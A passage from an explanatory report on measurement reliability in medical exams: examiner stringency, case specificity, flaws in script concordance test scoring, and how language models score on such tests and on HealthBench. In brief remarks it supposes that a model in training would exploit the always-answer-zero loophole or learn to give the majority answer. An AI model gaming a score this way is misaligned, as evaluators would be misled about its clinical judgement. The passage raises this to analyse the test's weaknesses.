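|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
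| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.82 |

Three of these designs use ten ratings per candidate, but their reliability ranges from 0.18 to 0.53 depending only on how the school spreads the ratings over cases. With a single case, even unlimited examiners could not raise reliability above 0.20, because they would all be watching the same performance. Using ten examiners on each of five cases is no more reliable than using one examiner on each of ten cases, although it produces five times as many ratings.

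So a school with a fixed number of ratings should spread them over as many cases as it can, unless PC is close to zero. But the formula doesn't account for the writer, the actor and the extra candidate time that each new case needs. Adding a second examiner to an existing case requires none of these. And if no case ever has two examiners, the school can't measure how much its examiners disagree. A sensible compromise is to use one examiner for most cases and two for a sample.

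The formula applies to rankings of candidates who all meet the same examiners. If different candidates meet different examiners, differences in the examiners' stringency add another source of error and lower the reliability.

### Why one case predicts the next so poorly

The large person-by-case component in the example represents case specificity. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) traces this finding to the early 1970s, when groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched doctors and students interview actors playing patients. One group asked the doctors and students to think aloud, and the other played back a videotape and asked what they had been thinking. Both groups were looking for a general skill of clinical problem-solving.

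The Michigan group found a general method that everyone used, from novices to experts. Within a few minutes, doctors and students thought of several possible diagnoses, then looked for evidence for and against each. The experts thought of better diagnoses, but not more of them, and no sooner. Success on one problem also correlated with success on another at only about 0.1 to 0.3, a finding that Arthur Elstein, a member of the group, called content specificity.

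Doctors know more about some diseases than others, but this does not seem to be enough to explain why their performance is inconsistent from case to case. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) reports that later studies found the same inconsistency among cases from a single specialty. According to a 2016 overview, *Clinical Reasoning*, performance is inconsistent even between cases with the same diagnosis.

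In *How specific is case specificity?* (2006), Norman and three colleagues analysed three of the Medical Council of Canada's key-feature examinations, which 6,342 graduating students took. Each had about 35 written cases, many with more than one question. The researchers measured how much a student's performance varied between cases and, separately, between questions about the same patient. The variation between questions was more than five times as large (0.111 against 0.020) and made up about 80% of the error. For a fixed amount of testing time, two or three questions per case gave the best reliability, and one question per case gave the worst.

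This is consistent with the advice to use more cases, because a second question gives the candidate something new to do, whereas a second examiner scores what the candidate has already done. But the Canadian result suggests that "case specificity" is partly a misnomer, at least in written tests, because much of the inconsistency is between one decision and the next.

Case specificity may partly reflect imprecise measurement rather than reasoning, a possibility Kreiter and Bergus raise in *Case Specificity*. With the invented components, two scores from different cases, each from one examiner, would correlate at only 0.10. If the examiners scored perfectly, so that R was zero, the correlation would rise to 0.20. Imprecise scoring would therefore halve the correlation, but even without it, a score on one case would poorly predict a score on another.

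Case specificity is compatible with general ability. Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical competence*, concluded that candidates need a general problem-solving ability as well as specific knowledge. If P were zero, the reliability would be zero no matter how many cases the candidate took.

### Hawks and doves in a national examination

Examiners who give low scores are often called hawks, and generous ones doves. Some of the best evidence about them comes from PLAB 2, an 18-station OSCE for doctors who qualified abroad and want to work in Britain's National Health Service. Each station has one examiner, who gives a domain score and a separate global grade. The domain score, out of 12, is the sum of marks for gathering information, clinical management and interpersonal skills. The global grade runs from 0 ("fail") to 3 ("good").

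In *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, Homer (2022) analysed 442 administrations of the examination, with 17,604 candidates and 862 examiners. The examiners worked at different stations on different days, so a statistical model could separate the effect of a harsh examiner from that of a difficult station. The model divided the variation in single-station results as follows.

| Source | Domain scores | Global grades |
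|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Examiner | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| Station | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| Examination | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Residual | 66.5% | 75.9% |

At a single station, the domain score depended more on the examiner than on the candidate. A typical candidate at a typical station would score about 6.5 out of 12 with an examiner harsher than three-quarters of the others, and 7.9 with one more lenient than three-quarters of the others. Examiners who were harsh in their scores were usually harsh in their grades too (correlation 0.76).

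Global grades depended less on the examiner than domain scores did, but they were less reliable because their residual variance was larger. Over 18 stations, reliability was 0.69 for global grades and 0.75 for domain scores.

Homer calculated the reliability of 0.75 by dividing the candidate variance by the sum of that variance and one-eighteenth of the residual variance. This leaves out examiner stringency, which is fair for ranking candidates who sat the examination together, since they all met the same 18 examiners. But a candidate's score might have been different on another day with other examiners. When Homer also counted the differences between examiners, stations and examinations as error, the reliability fell to 0.68.

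The residual includes case specificity, an examiner's reaction to a particular candidate, and chance. Homer could not separate them because each candidate took each station only once. A smaller OSCE at Keele University gives some idea of the proportions, because its examiners also scored videos of the same students. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* (Yeates and McCray, 2024) used estimates from that examination. The student-by-station variance was more than twice the variance between students, and the unexplained variation in the examiners' scoring was larger still.

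### Why the percentages differ so much

Homer's other studies of PLAB 2 give very different figures for the influence of examiners, because they divide up different quantities.

Homer (2020), in *Re-conceptualising and accounting for examiner (cut-score) stringency*, studied pass marks instead of candidates' scores. PLAB 2 sets the pass mark for each station by borderline regression, which fits a line to all candidates' domain scores against their global grades and takes the score on that line that corresponds to "borderline". Across 349 examinations, examiners accounted for 56% of the variance in pass marks and stations for only 6%.

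The 56% applies to pass marks, not to individual candidates' results. Each pass mark summarises up to 36 performances, which averages out most of the chance variation between candidates and leaves largely the examiner's own habits. Some of this examiner effect may be useful. If an examiner gives low scores but ordinary grades, borderline regression lowers the pass mark at that station, which protects the candidates from the low scores.

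Homer (2023), in *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, returned to candidates' scores but controlled for the global grade, to measure how much examiners' scores differ for performances that earned the same grade. Stringency accounted for 34% of the remaining variance. Another 7% came from differences in how examiners discriminate between grades, meaning how many marks they put between a poor performance and a good one. One examiner's scores might run from 40% for a "fail" to 75% for a "good", and another's from 20% to 95%. Their averages could be identical, so comparing averages to find strict and lenient examiners would miss the difference, even though a weak candidate would score higher with the first.

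The rise in the examiners' share of the variance from 16% to 34% does not show that examiners are twice as influential as the earlier study suggested. If both analyses use a percentage scale, the examiner component falls from about 67 to 46 in the second. The total variance falls much more, from about 419 to 138, because the global grade already explains most of the difference between good and bad performances.

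Figures from other examinations vary for similar reasons. Finn and colleagues cite estimates of 12% for the British physicians' membership examination, 29% for the mini-CEX and 44% for communication scores in an OSCE. Anyone quoting such a percentage should state what it is a percentage of and how many stations it covers.

Homer's 2023 study estimated how often examiners change a candidate's result by comparing the real decisions with those a typical examiner would have produced. The decision changed for 10.5% of results at single stations but only 3.7% of results for the whole examination. Most of the candidates whose overall result changed had failed and would have passed.

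### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein described the same problem for a wider audience in their 2021 book *Noise*, which covers judges, insurers and doctors as well as examiners. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) summarises the book's terms for cancer doctors. Bias is the average error, and noise is unwanted variation between judgements that should be identical. The average squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared.

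Level noise is a consistent difference between judges, which in an examination is the same as stringency. Pattern noise arises when judges react differently to particular cases. An examiner who is usually lenient but marks a badly taken drug history harshly adds pattern noise, and so does one who leaves unusually large gaps between grades. Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from temporary circumstances such as tiredness. The squares of level and pattern noise add up to the square of the total noise, just as variance components add up to the total variance.

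At Keele, on a scale from 6 to 27, differences in examiners' stringency (level noise) had an estimated standard deviation of 1.40 marks, and the other variation in their scoring had one of 2.35. Together they give a standard deviation of about 2.7 marks, and stringency accounts for only roughly a quarter of the variance. So even if all the examiners were equally stringent, most of the noise at a single station would remain.

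Occasion noise is harder to measure, because the same examiner would have to score the same performance twice. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* (Chong, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) describes one study in which the first student of the day scored 3.27% more than the last. Other research found the opposite, apparently because tired examiners miss mistakes. Examiners also tend to mark a borderline candidate lower after a run of good ones, although Yeates and McCray consider this effect minor.

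Case specificity means that a candidate's performance varies from case to case. If a candidate handles chest pain well and headaches badly, even perfect examiners would give two different scores, and both would be accurate. The difference causes error only when someone uses one of those scores to judge the candidate's general ability.

Another problem with the word "noise" is that it implies the judgements ought to agree. Suppose an examiner would give an anticoagulant to the 78-year-old woman with the tiny lung clot, and marks down every candidate who chooses monitoring. That examiner adds pattern noise, even though both choices are defensible. In his 2020 paper, Homer accepts that calling all such variation "error" can be too simple. A variance component, like a kappa, can't show whether an examiner was careless or had a legitimate disagreement.

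### Training, correction and wider sampling

Training examiners is the most popular remedy, but the evidence for it is disappointing. Finn and colleagues cite studies in which it failed to make examiners' scores more alike, and Yeates and McCray conclude from earlier research that neither training nor redesigned mark sheets has brought large improvements. Training does seem to lower the average mark, since untrained examiners tend to give higher marks. The 16% in PLAB 2 remained even though all the examiners had been trained and compared their standards in pairs before each examination that day. No one ran the examination with untrained examiners, so we don't know how much worse it would have been.

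A second remedy is to estimate each examiner's stringency and correct the scores for it. This is difficult when an examination takes place at several sites, because examiners at one site never see the students at another, so low scores could mean harsh examiners or weak students. Yeates and colleagues developed a method of filming a few students at each station and asking examiners at every site to score the same videos. One study of the method, *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, estimated that the same student would score up to 6.9% more with one group of examiners than with another.

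Yeates and McCray tested whether the corrected scores are more accurate by simulating students whose true scores were known. They gave each student a true score at every station, added realistic examiner errors, applied the correction, and repeated this 1,000 times for each design. With 12 stations and a 20% difference in stringency between sites, the correction removed 71% of the error. With no difference between sites, it increased the error by 2% in the 12-station examination and by 42% in an 18-station one, because the model's estimates of stringency included some random variation, and adjusting for it made the scores less accurate.

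Yeates and McCray therefore recommend keeping the original scores unless sites differ by about 10% to 20% of the scale. They cite a gap of that size, 16.3%, in a practice examination shared by four British medical schools.

Homer is also wary of correcting individual scores, and his own results support that caution. His 2022 model implied that the pass marks in PLAB 2 were about 3 percentage points too high, while his 2023 model, using the same data but different assumptions, implied that they were about 1 point too low. Under a simplified version of the pass rule, applying the 2022 model would have passed 1,750 candidates who had failed. Applying the 2023 model would have passed 574 who had failed and failed 69 who had passed. A candidate who failed could fairly question the choice of model. Even an examiner known to be harsh overall may not have been harsh with that particular candidate.

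Wider sampling has the best evidence, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which examiners are hawks. In PLAB 2, differences in examiner stringency have a standard deviation of about 1 mark out of 12 at one station, but only 0.23 marks when averaged over 18 stations with different examiners. In the simulation, increasing the number of stations from 6 to 18 cut the average error in the uncorrected scores from 0.81 marks to 0.48. Adding stations also reduces the effect of case specificity, which neither training nor correction can do.

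But sampling only cancels out differences that vary within the sample. When the simulated sites differed by 20%, the average error was about 2 marks whether there were 6, 12 or 18 stations, because each extra station at the harsh site added another harsh examiner. Sampling wouldn't cancel out a shared opinion either. If most of the available examiners would give the 78-year-old woman an anticoagulant and mark monitoring down, sampling more of them would make the score more reliable, and candidates who chose monitoring would lose marks more consistently.

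## Can a test be scored when the experts disagree about the answer?

Most examinations leave out questions on which experts disagree. The script concordance test (SCT) includes them, and gives each answer marks according to how many experts chose it. Bernard Charlin of the University of Montreal and several colleagues described the test in 2000. Its name refers to illness scripts, the memories of diseases that doctors build up with experience. The idea is that a candidate with good scripts will interpret new information about a patient much as experienced doctors do.

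### Vignette, option and new information

*Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test* (Sibert, Darmoni and colleagues, 2005) describes a version of the test for French urologists. In one vignette, or short case description, a 25-year-old man has fallen off a motorcycle and broken his pelvis. The question gives an option, here the diagnosis of a ruptured urethra, and a new piece of information, that he is bleeding from the urethra. The candidate marks how the information affects the option on a scale from −2 to +2. A −2 means the diagnosis is almost eliminated, 0 means the information has no effect, and +2 means it can only be this diagnosis.

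Further questions about the same man pair other diagnoses with other findings, and the candidate must consider each finding as if the others had not been found. Questions about tests and treatments have the same form, but their scale runs from "contraindicated" to "absolutely necessary".

*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) advises writers to leave enough out of the vignette that even an expert could not give a single solution. It also warns that answering 0 means the finding is irrelevant, not that the candidate has no opinion. A novice will find it hard to make that claim with confidence. A test with 20 cases and 60 questions takes about an hour and usually has a reliability above 0.75.

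The format has an advantage for cases like that of the 78-year-old woman with the tiny lung clot. An SCT might have doctors judge how a second radiologist's report that the gap on the scan could be an artefact would change the merit of an anticoagulant, rather than whether she should take one. A doctor who favoured the drug and one who favoured monitoring could both answer −1, because the report makes treatment less attractive to both. The question tests how they use a piece of evidence, largely separately from how much they fear a bleed. The separation isn't perfect, since a doctor who already had doubts may feel the report rules the drug out and answer −2.

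### Turning votes into marks

Experienced doctors set the key by taking the test themselves, each working alone. Fournier and colleagues recommend at least 15 of them for a high-stakes examination and see little benefit in more than 20. The usual way to turn their answers into marks is aggregate scoring:

credit for an answer = panel members who chose it ÷ panel members who chose the commonest answer

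Suppose ten doctors answer the question about the second radiologist. Six choose −1, three choose −2 and one chooses 0. A candidate who answers −1 gets 6/6, or 1 mark. An answer of −2 gets 3/6, or 0.5, and an answer of 0 gets 1/6, or 0.17. Nobody chose +1 or +2, so those answers get no marks. The candidate's score is their average mark over all the questions, as a percentage.

Now suppose a candidate answers like a randomly drawn member of the panel, choosing −1 with a probability of 0.6, −2 with 0.3 and 0 with 0.1. The expected credit is (0.6 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.17), or about 0.77. A candidate who always guesses the commonest answer gets 1. So someone whose judgement varies exactly as expert judgement does will lose almost a quarter of the marks, while someone who is good at predicting the majority loses none. (Even 0.77 is a little generous, because each panel member's own vote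 is in the key. If the examiners recalculated the key without it, the average would be 0.70, and the doctor who chose 0 would get nothing.)

A test-taker who perfectly imitated an expert could therefore score 77%. Charlin, Gagnon and colleagues point out in *Assessment in the Context of Uncertainty Using the Script Concordance Test* that raw scores are meaningful only if the reader also knows the panel's average and spread.

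By the same arithmetic, a language model trained with aggregate credit as its reward signal would learn to give the majority's answer every time, however defensible the minority's was. Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities avoid this problem, but they require the candidate to state probabilities.

The credit for an answer also depends on how the other panelists voted. An answer chosen by three of ten doctors earns half credit when the most popular answer has six votes, but full credit when the panel splits 3–3–2–1–1, because the other seven doctors are more divided.

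*Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* (Goos, Schubach and colleagues, 2016) compared aggregate scoring with several alternatives. Two deduct marks according to how far an answer is from the panel's most common answer or its mean answer. Another gives a mark only for the most common answer, as a multiple-choice test would. For the ten doctors above, whose mean answer is −1.2, the credits are as follows.

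| Answer | Panel votes | Aggregate | Distance from commonest answer | Distance from mean | Single best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 |
| −1 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |

When Goos and colleagues scored 56 students on a test about acute abdominal pain, reliability was 0.75 with aggregate scoring, 0.79 with distance from the mean, and 0.68 with a single best answer. Partial credit seems to recover some information that is lost with a single best answer. But the distance methods give about half a mark to a candidate who thinks the radiologist's doubts make treatment more attractive. None of the ten doctors believed this, and better reliability is a poor reason to give credit for it.

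### What the scores seem to measure

People with more training generally score higher. In a radiation oncology test, medical students working on the wards averaged 51.6% and residents 71.2%. In a neurology test, the averages were 63.6% and 70.3%, although only eight students took it. Goos and colleagues rescaled their scores so that the experts averaged 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and the students averaged 63.9. That gap is harder to interpret because the experts were the same 16 surgeons who had set the key, so their votes raised their scores. There is also some evidence that SCT answers predict how candidates will later reason in oral examinations. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of examinations in German-speaking countries, cites research from 2001 that found this.

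Residents also know more facts than students, so their higher scores don't show that the test measures reasoning. Goos and colleagues found almost no relation between their students' SCT scores and multiple-choice results (the two shared 0.9% of their variance), and took this as a sign that the SCT measures something other than factual knowledge. But with only 56 students, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.35. We would also expect some correlation, because knowing more about appendicitis should help people interpret its symptoms.

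Asking candidates why they chose an answer provides more direct evidence. In *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020), 209 Australian medical students wrote down their reasoning for each of 11 to 15 questions. Their reasoning matched the experts' for 99.6% of the answers that earned full credit and 99.4% of those that earned partial credit. It was faulty for 99.0% of the answers that earned no credit.

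These percentages may be too high, because one researcher judged all the explanations and the school had already rewritten or discarded any question on which the panel split into two camps or scattered across the scale. The study shows that the marks follow the reasoning in simple cases where the experts mostly agree, which are also the cases where an SCT is least needed.

One question was still flawed because its vignette left out a fact. A man has had pain in the upper abdomen for three days, and the candidate learns that antacids relieve it. The candidate must judge whether this makes an endoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the stomach with a camera, more or less appropriate. Most of the panel answered −2, because the procedure is invasive and the man has no worrying symptoms. Some students, unlike the panel, assumed that the pain kept coming back and chose +1 or +2. They got no credit,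 although their reasoning was sound on that assumption. The school added a line saying he had never had such pain before.

In *How do cognitive processes influence script concordance test responses?*, Gawad, Wood and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten residents and five staff surgeons about their answers. Past experience and conscious deliberation both played a part, as the theory of the test predicts. But the answers also depended on how people understood particular terms, whether they disagreed with the plan in the vignette, and whether they wanted to appear confident or humble. The scale runs from "ruled out" to "certain", so wanting to appear humble moves an answer towards the middle.

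### The case against the scoring

By 2013 some reviewers thought the SCT might soon be ready for high-stakes examinations. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage disagreed strongly in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test* (2013) and advised against aggregate scoring.

Critics objected that aggregate scoring produces logically inconsistent keys. If four panel members think a finding makes a diagnosis more likely and three think it makes it less likely, both answers earn credit, although the finding cannot do both for the same patient. In questions about treatment, experts may differ because they weigh risks differently. In questions about diagnosis, there is a fact about how much more often the finding occurs in people with the disease than in people without it, even if no one has measured it. A split panel may then include doctors who are mistaken, and their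 answers earn credit at the same rate as anyone else's. Researchers can sometimes check for such mistakes by comparing the panel's judgements with likelihood ratios, which express how strongly a finding counts for or against a disease. Ahmadi and colleagues made this comparison in 2014 for emergency consultants' judgements on the script concordance test (SCT), and defenders of the test list that study among the evidence against it.

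Lineberry and colleagues also found that most reliability studies did not account for several sources of error. The studies reported coefficient alpha, which shows whether candidates who do well on some questions also do well on others. Alpha cannot show whether another panel would have produced a different key, or whether the same panel would give the same answers next year. These studies never varied the panel, which generalizability theory treats as a facet (a potential source of measurement error).

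Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019), in *Experts’ responses in script concordance tests*, tested whether experts answer consistently. They asked ten Argentine gastroenterologists who had set the key for a script concordance test to answer 15 of its cases again nine months later. Agreement with their own earlier answers was low, with a kappa of 0.33 even with partial credit for near misses. In 20% of their responses the experts said they would not ordinarily consider the proposed action, and in 36% they would have collected more information first. After reading their colleagues' reasons, they changed their preferred answer 20% of the time.

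A key built from such answers partly reflects what ten people thought in a particular month. Wan and colleagues reply that the cases in this study were complex and controversial, and that experts vary less on simpler ones. That is probably true, but a test for uncertain situations can't use only simple cases.

The most damaging criticism in the 2013 paper was that extreme answers earn less credit, on average, than answers near the middle of the scale. Lineberry and colleagues blame the criteria for choosing questions and a statistical artefact of the format. Test writers prefer questions that divide the panel, so they may leave out those on which almost everyone answers −2 or +2, which tend to have clear solutions. The midpoint can also pick up stray votes from both sides, but an answer at the end of the scale has a neighbour on only one.

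A reanalysis of a published test showed that candidates could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question, without reading any of them, would have outscored most of the actual candidates.

### The replies, and a retest

Charlin's group answered in the same journal with a letter titled *Scoring the Script Concordance Test: not a black and white issue* (Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin, 2013). The critics replied with *Script concordance tests: strong inferences about examinees require stronger evidence* (Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, 2014). Several years later, some of the test's proponents produced some stronger evidence.

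In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) noted that the 2013 reanalysis used one test with a panel of eight, well below the recommended 15. They repeated the reanalysis on three published tests with larger panels, and calculated what a candidate would have scored by answering 0 to every question or by guessing at random.

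| Test | Panel members | Students' average | Residents' average | Always answering 0 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 42 | 51.6 | 71.2 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 16 | 63.6 | 70.3 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| General surgery | 21 | none took it | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

With these panels, the trick no longer beats most candidates. It scores 0.7, 1.7 and 2.2 standard deviations below the average candidate on the three tests, so the small panel probably exaggerated the 2013 result. But it still scores far too well. In radiation oncology, a candidate who ignored every question would have matched the average student. If the pass mark were two standard deviations below the mean, a common choice, that candidate would have passed two of the three tests.

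Lubarsky and colleagues, who defend the test, accept this as a significant threat to its validity. They found no sign that real candidates had used the trick, since students, residents and panel members all chose 0 about equally often. But the candidates had little reason to look for it. A computer system in training would try far more answers than a student does, and would keep whatever raised the score.

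The proposed remedy is to remove questions whose most common answer is 0. In the radiation oncology test, cutting these from 24% of the questions to about 7% lowered the score of a candidate who always answers 0 to more than two standard deviations below the mean, while alpha fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. Lubarsky and colleagues worry about the effect on the test's content, because doctors need to recognise when a finding is irrelevant and the SCT is one of the few tests of that skill. They also cite work by See, Tan and Lim, who found that candidates no longer gained by avoiding the extremes if −2 or +2 was the most common answer to half the questions. Reaching that proportion would require many more questions with clear answers.

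Changing the scoring method would not necessarily help either. If the score falls with distance from the panel's most common answer, choosing the midpoint of a four-step scale always earns at least half a mark, because the midpoint is never more than two steps from that answer.

The test is still in use. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, an evaluation of a training course, used a scoring key set by 13 geriatricians and states that the scores show agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an external standard. The evidence supports that modest interpretation reasonably well, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that one candidate reasons better than another who scored a few points lower.

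### Giving the test to language models

McCoy and colleagues adapted the SCT for language models in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (NEJM AI, 2025). They assembled 750 questions from ten collections covering several countries and specialties. Nine of the collections had never been released, so their answers were less likely to be in the models' training data. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 fully trained physicians.

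PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the paper for doctors, gives scores for five of the ten models. OpenAI's o3 came first with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o (63.9%), o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek R1 (55.5%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (52.1%). The models matched or beat the students on several of the examinations but did not reach the level of senior residents or fully trained physicians. All of these models are old now, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the way they lost marks may be a more lasting problem.

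Even a doctor who answered exactly as the panel did would score below 100%, so 67.8% can't be read as an ordinary mark out of 100. Always answering 0 earned about 52% or 53% on the three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues examined. Gemini scored 52.1% on different questions, so the comparison is loose, but a model that scores about as well as it would by always answering 0 has shown very little. A benchmark of this kind should report the panel's average score and the score that always answering 0 would earn on its own questions.

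McCoy and colleagues concluded that the models were overconfident. They chose −2 and +2 too often, and they often failed to notice that a piece of information should change nothing. This tendency was worst in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, found that the reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. PcMED Project suggests that training a model to reason step by step might make it less flexible in uncertain situations. That explanation does not easily account for o3, a reasoning model that had the highest score of all.

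### Overconfident models or a cautious key?

The models lost marks for extreme answers (−2 or +2), which Lineberry and colleagues had said the scoring treats unfairly. In the three tests that Lubarsky's team analysed, −2 or +2 was the panel's most common answer to only 15% to 29% of the questions. A candidate who can't decide between +1 and +2 will therefore usually score better by choosing +1, regardless of the patient's condition. People may learn this from experience with rating scales, or avoid extreme answers out of modesty. A model that doesn't avoid them would score lower and look overconfident even if its medical judgement were as good.

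Differences in the scale's wording make this worse. Sibert and colleagues used +2 to mean that the diagnosis was the only one possible, but Wan and colleagues used it to mean "much more likely". Suppose a finding raises the probability of a disease from 5% to 50%. The odds have risen nineteenfold, so +2 would be right on Wan's scale. It would be badly wrong on Sibert's, because the disease is still as likely to be absent as present. Someone who answers +2 may be overconfident about the patient or may only be describing a large change in probability.

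Still, the scoring key can't explain everything, because comparing how often models and doctors choose the extremes doesn't depend on how many marks each answer earns. But the comparison requires doctors and models to use the scale in the same way, and the interviews by Gawad and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do.

A fairly easy check would be to change every −2 to −1 and every +2 to +1 in both the doctors' and the models' answers, then score them all again. If both groups' scores rose about equally, the key would more likely be the problem. If the models' scores rose much more, the models would have a habit that the doctors lack. Researchers could also collapse the scale to three points, so that only the direction of the change counts. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* reports that Lineberry and colleagues favour a three-point scale.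 On that scale, a model would lose no marks for overconfidence about the size of a change, but it would still lose marks for reacting to irrelevant information.

Neither check can show whether the doctors were right to be cautious. For that, a model has to state probabilities that researchers can compare with what happened to real patients. If it gives many patients a 95% chance of having a disease and only 80% of them have it, the model is overconfident regardless of what a panel thinks.

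Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, came closer to this by using intensive-care records. They gave models the evidence about a patient as it developed and measured the error in the models' predictions. When a model could see an earlier judgement and changed its estimate, the error grew more often than it shrank. The models also reacted more strongly to evidence that a patient's breathing was getting worse than to matched evidence that it was improving. When the researchers kept the current evidence the same but raised the earlier estimate of risk from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26.2 percentage points. So the models update badly even when they are scored without an expert panel. But leaning on an earlier estimate is a different fault from jumping to extremes, and could even counteract it.

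Research on clinical writing more closely matches the overconfidence that McCoy and colleagues described. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested whether three models preserved the uncertainty in 1,200 clinical documents when summarising or revising them. With ordinary instructions, the models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time. They turned about two in five of the diagnostic statements they retained into definite claims by removing words such as "possible". Scoring this requires no expert opinion about the right diagnosis, because the original document shows how certain its writer was. However, a model might drop "possible" just to shorten a sentence, so the result doesn't prove that the model was more certain about the patient.

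Together with McCoy's results, this makes it likely that the overconfidence was at least partly real. We can't determine how large it was from the SCT scores until someone separates it from the effects of the scoring.

The question will matter more if models also set the answer keys. In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, ChatGPT-4o wrote a 32-question SCT for 25 medical students, and six language models replaced the expert panel. If models do overuse the extremes of the scale, their answer key would reward students for doing the same.

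### Emergency cases with one agreed answer

Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) wrote 787 SCT-style questions for *ER-Reason* about 194 real emergency patients, using de-identified hospital notes. In a traditional SCT, candidates must treat each finding separately, and Fournier and colleagues advise against questions that build on one another. In *ER-Reason*, however, the evidence accumulates through the visit as it would for a doctor. At each step, the model indicates how the new evidence changes a diagnosis and ranks the possible diagnoses again.

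Two emergency physicians answered each question independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Each model's score is its kappa with this consensus, weighted to penalise each answer in proportion to how far off it is. A model that answered 0 to everything would have a kappa of zero, so this method closes the loophole in aggregate scoring. An answer of +2 where the doctors said +1 is penalised only a quarter as much as an answer at the wrong end of the scale.

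On this measure GPT-5.2 scored 0.677 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.662. Extended reasoning did not help, with scores of 0.676 and 0.652. It also had no consistent effect on how often the models gave a non-zero answer, which indicates a revised judgment. With extended reasoning, Claude's count rose from 418 to 737, while GPT-5.2's fell from 354 to 323. These counts don't fit a general rule that reasoning makes models overreact, although a non-zero answer can be correct and need not be extreme.

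The models did much better when they could read a physician's explanation of the evidence. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.677 to 0.795. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models may have the medical knowledge but struggle to structure and update their beliefs. They also acknowledge that an explanation may point the model to the diagnosis that matters. In one of their examples, the explanation very nearly gives the answer by stating that a fast pulse is a nonspecific sign that could also come from fever or dehydration.

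Mehandru and colleagues wanted models to agree with physicians at least as well as physicians agree with each other. It is not clear from these numbers whether they do, because the physicians' agreement is given as a percentage and the models' as a kappa. The two physicians chose exactly the same answer on only 52.6% of the questions. On the other 47% or so, the key depends on a third physician's decision, and a model that agreed with the overruled physician loses marks, whereas aggregate scoring would have given it some credit.

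## How consistently do doctors grade the answers of medical AI?

If a rubric works, two doctors using it on the same AI answer should give nearly the same grade. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built with 262 physicians from 60 countries, has produced enough grades to check this.

### HealthBench's criteria

HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic conversations about health. Physicians wrote a rubric for each one, with more than 48,000 criteria in all, and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, gives the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles and whose doctor wants her to start insulin. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for describing safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It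 loses 8 points if it invents clinical information and 2 if it is too technical. The score is the total divided by the 22 available positive points, so an answer that meets all four positive criteria but invents a test result scores 14/22, or 0.64.

Normally, a model grader decides which criteria an answer meets. To check the graders, OpenAI had physicians mark answers "met" or "not met" on 34 consensus criteria, which cover important behaviours and apply to many conversations. Inspect Evals describes these as behaviours on which physicians strongly agree, so doctors might disagree more about the other criteria.

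### How often the doctors disagreed

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Each judgement concerns one item, which is an answer paired with a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 items, nearly all of which had two raters.

The average pair of doctors disagreed on 22% of items. Because 77% of the labels were "met", two doctors who assigned labels at random in that proportion would disagree on about 35% (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so the kappa is roughly 0.38. That is somewhat higher than the kappa of 0.28 for major depression in the DSM-5 trials. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports higher kappas, from 0.555 to 0.656, for a German panel judging whether answers were correct.

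Borgohain and Mariathas then split the variance in the labels by source. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% and differences between criteria for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% that neither explained.

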